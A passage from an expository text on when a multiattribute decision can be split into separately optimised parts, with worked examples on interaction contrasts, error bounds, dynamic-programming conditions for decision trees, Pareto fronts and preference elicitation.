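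A diagram helps with the first two steps. *Introducing Multiobjective Complex Systems* (Dietz, Klamroth and colleagues, 2018) draws a point for each variable, each subsystem and each constraint that links subsystems. Lines join each variable to the subsystems it enters, and each subsystem to the constraints it shares. A variable is called global if it enters more than one subsystem. The café's opening hours are global because they affect how well both the menu and the music do. If a kitchen and a stage would both need the back room, the space in that room is a linking constraint. The diagram shows where problems are possible, but not how serious they are. Suppose the partners measure the room and find space for both, so all eight combinations are feasible.

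In the third step, the partners find that cakes are better by day and hot meals are better in the evening, with or without music. Music is worse than silence by day and better in the evening, whatever the menu. The choices of menu and music therefore both depend on the hours, but not on each other.

A tester who tries only a few settings may miss a reversal. *CUI Networks* (Engel and Wellman, 2008) gives values for combinations of three levels of wealth, three levels of health, and a home in the city or the countryside. The city is at least as good in eight of the nine combinations of wealth and health. Only a poor person at the highest level of health prefers the countryside, which has a value of 4 against 3 for the city. A tester who looked at two or three typical people would probably conclude that the choice of home was separable.

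The fourth step uses the *interaction contrast*, the quantity I that came to 14 for the dinner and is 0 for any additive U. In the café, it depends on how the partners fix the third part:

| Pair | Third part | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Menu and hours | No music | 5 |
| Menu and hours | Music | 7 |
| Hours and music | Cakes | 3 |
| Hours and music | Hot meals | 5 |
| Menu and music | Day | −1 |
| Menu and music | Evening | 1 |

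A nonzero contrast can be harmless, as with the apples and bananas. Engel and Wellman repeat an example in which being rich and healthy is worth 5, being rich and sick 1, being poor and healthy 2, and being poor and sick 0. The contrast is 5 + 0 − 1 − 2 = 2, but being healthy is better whether one is rich or poor, and being rich is better whether one is healthy or sick. The third step comes before the fourth because it shows whether an interaction reverses a ranking, whereas the contrast shows how large the interaction is.

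Calculating the contrast requires numerical utilities, which people can get from gambles. If they have only a ranking, they can test double cancellation instead. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) starts from a method that gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any other outcome, the person considers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and states what chance of the best would make the gamble exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. This chance is the outcome's utility. If the partners would be indifferent between the present café and a gamble with a 43 per cent chance of the best café and a 57 per cent chance of the worst, the present café has a utility of 0.43, or 6 on the table's scale from 3 to 10.

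A small contrast may only reflect errors in the four judgements it combines. If each judgement could be wrong by 0.5, the contrast could be wrong by 2, so the partners couldn't tell from a small contrast whether the menu and the music interact.

In the fifth step, the partners learn nothing new by changing one part at a time, since that is how they reached their decision. They need to change two parts together. Hot meals in the evening are worth 7, compared with 6 for the present plan, and adding music raises the value to 10. With ten parts of two options each, an assembled choice has 1,023 alternatives, of which 10 differ in one part and 45 in two. Checking those 55 takes little work, but it will miss an improvement that needs three changes at once.

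### How large can the loss be?

Suppose the partners approximate U by a sum of part scores, S. Let e be the largest absolute difference between S and U over all outcomes. If every combination is feasible, choosing the highest-scoring option in each part loses at most 2e.

To prove this, let p be the assembled choice and x the best outcome. Every part of p has the highest score available, so no outcome has a higher sum than p. Therefore

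U(x) ≤ S(x) + e ≤ S(p) + e ≤ U(p) + 2e.

The first step holds because S understates U by at most e, and the last because S overstates U by at most e. Only the middle step depends on which combinations are feasible, so the same bound holds under a shared constraint if someone picks the feasible combination with the highest sum of scores.

The interaction contrast gives a minimum for e. A sum of scores has a contrast of 0, so the errors at the four outcomes must make up the whole contrast, and at least one error must be a quarter of it or more. For the dinner, e is therefore at least 14/4 = 3.5. The closest sum reaches this minimum, ranks fish first, and scores both wines equally. If the host serves fish with red, the loss is 7, which equals 2e, so no general bound can be smaller than 2e.

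In the café, the menu and music together interact with the hours more strongly than either does alone. The contrast is 10 + 6 − 3 − 3 = 10, so e is at least 2.5. One of the closest sums starts at 3.5 and adds 2 for evening hours, 1 for hot meals and 1 for music. The bound allows a loss of 5, but choosing by these scores gives the best café.

The partners can confirm this by judging the assembled choice itself. Its sum is 7.5, and no outcome has a higher one, so no outcome is worth more than 7.5 + 2.5 = 10. They judge the choice to be worth 10, and this single judgement proves that it is the best, reducing the possible loss from 5 to 0.

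Finding e is harder than using it because e is the largest error across all outcomes. Testing a sample of outcomes shows only that e is at least as large as the worst error in the sample. The outcome with the highest sum is also more likely to be overrated than a randomly sampled one, since people are more likely to choose a combination when its scores overrate it.

An estimate of e also becomes out of date when new options appear. Suppose a delivery firm has a lorry and a van, and two roads. A new tunnel then opens, which is quick for the van but too low for the lorry:

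| | Main road | Ring road | New tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Van | 9 | 7 | 11 |

Before the tunnel opened, the lorry was 1 better than the van on either road, so U was additive and e was 0. When the tunnel opens, the person who plans routes tries it with the van and scores it 2 above the main road. The person who chooses vehicles still prefers the lorry, so they send the lorry through the tunnel. That is worth 3, whereas sending the van would have been worth 11, so the loss is 8. Under the old scores, the lorry in the tunnel would be worth 12, which is 9 too high, so e has risen from 0 to 9.

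Refitting the scores helps but doesn't remove the loss. The contrast between the vehicles on the main road and in the tunnel is 9, so no sum of separate scores can have an error below 2.25. Choosing by the closest sum means sending the van along the main road, which is worth 9, or 2 less than the best choice.

### What the checks can miss

Ten parts with two options each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. There are 45 pairs of parts and 256 ways to fix the other eight parts for each pair, which gives 45 × 256 = 11,520 contrasts. All of these can be calculated from the values of the 1,024 outcomes, but judging those outcomes at one a minute would take about 17 hours.

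A tester can save time by fixing the other parts in only one way, but this can miss interactions. The shorter test needs only 56 outcomes: the starting point, the 10 single changes and the 45 double changes. Suppose a contract is worth 100 if three people sign it and nothing otherwise. Starting from no signatures, one or two signatures are worth nothing, so all the contrasts are 0 even though the signatures interact.

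Averaging the contrasts over many settings catches this case but misses another. If three parts are each coded as +1 or −1 and U is their product, the contrast between the first two parts is 4 when the third is +1 and −4 when it is −1, so it averages 0. The contrasts for the other pairs also average 0. The jacket, trousers and shirt from the first section have this structure, since a red shirt is good if the suit matches and bad if it doesn't. Someone who looked only at averages would conclude that the clothes don't interact, even though the best choice of each depends on the other two.

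Small contrasts can also add up. Suppose there are ten possible improvements, and each pair adds an extra 1 unit of value if both are made. Every pairwise contrast is then 1, but all ten together add an extra 45, and any five add an extra 10. The contrast between two bundles of five is therefore 45 − 10 − 10 = 25, so e is at least 6.25.

Testing bundles does give a guarantee. Suppose that, for any two bundles of changes with no part in common, the value of making both is within Δ of the sum of their separate values. Kalton and Roberts proved that some sum of scores is then within KΔ of U everywhere, where the constant K doesn't depend on the number of parts and is at most 44.5. *Halving the original Kalton–Roberts upper bound for nearly additive set functions* (2026) lowers this bound to about half, and *Approximate modularity* (2020) shows that K can't be less than 3. *Approximate Modularity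 Revisited* (2016) also considers a stronger test that includes overlapping bundles, for which the constant is the same or smaller.

With the 2026 bound, the decomposition loss is at most about 45Δ, which is reassuring only if Δ is tiny. Ten parts also have 28,501 pairs of bundles to test. Fitting a sum to the 1,024 outcomes and measuring e directly would be easier than testing every pair.

All these tests depend on somebody's judgement of complete outcomes, because part scores alone contain no information about how the parts interact. If the partners have never run a restaurant, their figure of 10 may be a guess, and calculating contrasts from it won't make it more accurate.

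### When a proof can replace testing

Sometimes the structure of a problem guarantees that separate solutions are safe. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, study decision trees, which classify cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question divides the cases into two groups. A program can then look for the best smaller tree for each group and combine the results, a method called dynamic programming. They prove that the two searches can be separate if and only if the problem meets three conditions:

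- The cost of a decision depends only on the decision itself and the current state, which here consists of the cases that reach it and the questions already asked.
- The rule for combining results *preserves order*: replacing one group's result with a better one always makes the combined result better.
- If a smaller tree breaks a constraint, no best tree contains it.

Other rules besides addition preserve order, as in the basic safe case. The definition is slightly stricter than that case, because the combined result must improve whenever any part improves. Taking the larger of two completion times doesn't qualify, because reducing the smaller one changes nothing. Two workshops that work at the same time can still plan separately and finish as early as possible. But a manager who wanted every best plan would miss those in which the faster workshop wastes some time without delaying the finish.

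The third condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose a bank wants to approve equal shares of two groups of 100 applicants each, and its tree first asks whether they have a steady job:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 50 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| No steady job | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| All applicants | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The whole tree treats the groups equally, but neither branch does. A program that required equal treatment in every branch would throw both away.

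Van der Linden and colleagues solve this by having each branch record two different totals. The first adds the share of group A that the branch approves to the share of group B that it refuses. Over the whole tree, this equals 1 plus group A's approval rate minus group B's, so a limit of 1.01 allows group A an advantage of at most one percentage point. The second total does the same with the groups reversed. In the example, the first total is 0.8 for the steady-job branch and 0.2 for the other, which add up to 1. Neither total can fall as the program adds branches, so the program can safely discard any branch that already exceeds the limit. In their tests on 12 datasets, the program was several orders of magnitude faster than two general-purpose methods on this kind of problem.

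Each branch now has several numbers, so the program keeps a Pareto front for it instead of a single best tree. *Approximate solutions to the multiple-choice knapsack problem by multiobjectivization and Chebyshev scalarization* (Bednarczuk, Kaliszewski and Miroforidis, 2023) proves that if every objective is a sum over the parts and the options combine freely, each part of a Pareto-optimal whole is Pareto-optimal among its own options. This justifies keeping only the front in those cases. If a part were not Pareto-optimal, replacing it with an option that dominates it would improve the whole, which is also why the planners of the two pumps could discard bad options.

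The converse is false. In their example, a buyer chooses one option from each of two categories. The first offers A, with a profit of 2 and a cost of 1.9, or B, with a profit of 3 and a cost of 3. The second offers C, with a profit of 4 and a cost of 2, or D, with a profit of 2 and a cost of 1. All four options are Pareto-optimal within their categories, but one of the combinations isn't:

| Combination | Profit | Cost |
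|---|---|---|
| A and C | 6 | 3.9 |
| A and D | 4 | 2.9 |
| B and C | 7 | 5 |
| B and D | 5 | 4 |

Together, B and D bring less profit than A and C and cost more, because the buyer has paid for the worse of two upgrades instead of the better one. Replacing A with B adds 1 unit of profit for an extra cost of 1.1, while replacing D with C adds 2 units for an extra cost of 1.

If both categories use the same exchange rate between profit and cost, they avoid this mistake, much as the two projects did when they paid the same charge per hour. But some Pareto-optimal combinations can't be found this way. Bednarczuk and colleagues tested a method based on common rates on 40 random problems with a limited budget. In the 30 problems where profits and costs were unrelated, it came within 0.03 per cent of the best profit. In the other ten, where they were weakly correlated, it fell short by up to 5.7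 per cent. A further search improved 8 of the 40 results and reduced the largest gap to 2 per cent.

### Learning first and applying preferences afterwards

A decision can also be split into learning what is true and choosing what to do. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) examines when developers can train a model without preferences and let users apply their own later.

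Suppose half of a factory's machines have a fault. An unnecessary repair costs 6 and a missed fault costs 4, so a manager should repair a machine if the chance of a fault is at least 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. Developers can train a model to estimate this chance as accurately as possible and let the manager apply the threshold, or they can build the costs into the training by giving one kind of error more weight.

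If learning were free, both methods would lead to the same repairs. But data, training time and the model's size are limited, and the weights affect which differences between machines are worth learning. Under Gans's conditions, the weighted model learns less, so its estimates lie closer to the average:

| Training | Estimated chance of a fault | Machines repaired | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
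| Without preferences | 0.2 or 0.8 | Those at 0.8 | 1 |
| With preferences | 0.45 or 0.55 | None | 2 |

In the first row, the manager misses faults in a fifth of the machines estimated at 0.2 and needlessly repairs a fifth of those estimated at 0.8, so the average cost is (0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 6)/2 = 1. In the second, no estimate reaches the 0.6 threshold, so the manager repairs nothing and leaves faults in half the machines. The manager can't recover the lost information by moving the threshold.

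The result holds for any costs. Each action's expected value is a straight-line function of the probability of a fault. A manager who always takes the best action gets the highest of these values at each probability, so the graph of the manager's expected value is a curve that bends upwards. With such a curve, spreading the estimates further around the same average can't lower the average value. A model trained without preferences is therefore at least as good for any user who maximises expected utility, including one whose costs change later.

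Gans's main theorem covers predictions with two possible outcomes. It assumes that building in preferences reduces the benefit of learning more, and that one of the two resulting models is at least as informative as the other in a precise sense. For a common training method that weights the two outcomes, Gans shows that the first assumption holds everywhere only if neither weight is above 1. With larger weights, which are common in practice, training with preferences could make the model more informative, so developers have to check whether it does.

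Users must also be able to apply the estimates. Gans cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI but often overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. If using detailed probabilities takes effort, a simpler model with built-in preferences can be better, either because the effort saved is worth more than the information lost or because users would ignore the detailed model altogether. But developers could also keep the detailed model and show users a few risk categories or a recommendation.

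Gans applies the same question to language models trained on human feedback. Training towards a goal helps if the goal is fixed and the reward measures it correctly, but when users weigh several criteria differently, training a model strongly for one set of weights can do worse than choosing among varied answers afterwards. Suppose one answer scores 9 for brevity and 2 for detail, and another scores 3 and 10. A model trained to be brief will nearly always give the first, so someone who wants only detail gets 2 instead of 10. Gans compares such a model with an ideal system that always finds the best answer for each user. A real system would need time to generate several answers and a reliable way to score them.

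### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on which check failed. If only two or three parts interact, one person can take charge of all of them. This is the safest repair for those parts, but the number of options to compare grows quickly. Three parts with ten options each become one part with a thousand. The café has only eight combinations, so the partners could decide everything together.

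A larger business could use generalised additive utility. In the café, only the hours interact strongly with the other parts, so the partners can score the hours and menu in one table and the hours and music in another. The two scores add up to within 0.25 of U, so choosing the combination with the highest total loses at most 0.5. One partner finds the best menu for each choice of hours, another finds the best music for each, and the third compares the totals. With ten options for each part, the tables need 200 numbers instead of 1,000.

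*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) studies models that score only single parts and pairs, as a step towards making generalised additive utility usable in practice. For ten two-option parts, such a model needs at most 56 independent numbers, instead of 1,024 for an undivided U. But it can't represent the jacket, trousers and shirt, and it would also fail on Engel and Wellman's example. With scores for at most two parts at a time, the extra value of living in the city would be a number that depends on wealth plus a number that depends on health, so becoming rich would change this extra value by the same amount at any level of health. In their values, going from a medium income to wealth raises it from 0 to 2 for people at top fitness, but leaves it at 1 for people who are sick.

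A third repair is to choose different parts. Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, in *Computing Optimal Subsets*, describe a president who appoints a committee of three senators. Scoring the senators one by one wouldn't work, because the value of one member depends on the others. Instead, the president scores three properties of the whole committee: whether at least two members are Republican or conservative, whether at least two are experienced, and whether at least one is liberal. The first two interact:

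| | At least two experienced | Fewer than two experienced |
|---|---|---|
| At least two Republicans or conservatives | 10 | 8 |
| Fewer than two | 2 | 5 |

The president wants a friendly committee to be experienced, so that its recommendations carry weight, but not an unfriendly one, because experience would make it harder to influence. A liberal member adds 1 in every case. Six numbers therefore describe the president's preferences over any set of candidates, even though a committee of ten can be chosen from a hundred in about 17 trillion ways. Redefining the parts makes the preference easier to state, but someone still has to find senators who produce the desired properties, and Binshtok and colleagues prove that finding the best set is computationally hard in general.

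The last option is to keep the original parts and have someone review the result under U. The reviewer can ignore any outcome whose summed score is more than 2e below the highest, because the 2e bound means it must be worse than the assembled choice. With the partners' simple sum, e is 2.5 and all eight cafés are within 5 of the top, so the reviewer would have to consider them all. With the two tables, e is 0.25 and no other café is within 0.5 of the top, so there is nothing to review. A final review works best when the interactions are small enough to leave a short list.

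### How well do elicitation methods find interactions?

Most methods of *elicitation* (learning someone's preferences by asking questions) save effort by assuming some independence. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas, 2012) reports that additive models are the most widely used in practice, although generalised additive models are more flexible. Once the attributes are grouped, each question can concern one small group, such as the café's hours and menu.

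Braziunas also avoids learning U exactly. His method picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, given what the answers have ruled out. Suppose the partners know that hot meals in the evening are worth 7 without music and somewhere between 6 and 10 with it. They could lose at most 1 by choosing music, but up to 3 by doing without it. They should choose music, and ask further questions only if avoiding a possible loss of 1 is worth the trouble.

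But these questions only fill in the scores for groups that somebody has already chosen. If the groups are wrong, accurate answers within each group won't reveal it. Engel and Wellman consider finding the groups a serious difficulty. People can judge whether two attributes are independent, but some generalised additive structures don't follow from any set of these judgements, and nobody has an intuitive question that would identify them.

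They therefore propose asking about a weaker condition, conditional utility independence. In their example, the person's attitude to gambles on wealth is the same in the city and the countryside, as long as health stays fixed. At top fitness, the three levels of wealth are worth 12, 6 and 3 in the city and 10, 6 and 4 in the countryside. Multiplying the first set by two thirds and adding 2 gives the second, so both sets give the same ranking of all gambles on wealth. A program can use this pattern to store fewer numbers, even though wealth affects where the person prefers to live.

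*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) infers from data which attributes interact. Its model describes each option by which attributes are present or absent, and can represent any ranking of the options. It includes positive and negative interactions, but stays as simple as the stated preferences allow. When there is too little data to compare two options, the model makes no prediction. This is useful in a safety check because the designer can then ask about that comparison next.

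The paper's numerical tests use synthetic preferences. They can show whether a method recovers interactions the researchers built in, but not how often real people have such interactions or whether tired people answer consistently. They are therefore weak evidence that a questionnaire will find the interactions that matter in a business or a hospital. Designers can get more direct evidence by asking people to judge a few complete outcomes that the fitted model ranks near the top. If those judgements differ from the model by more than the designers' estimate of e, that estimate was too low, and either the groups are too small, the scores are wrong, or the model omits something people care about.
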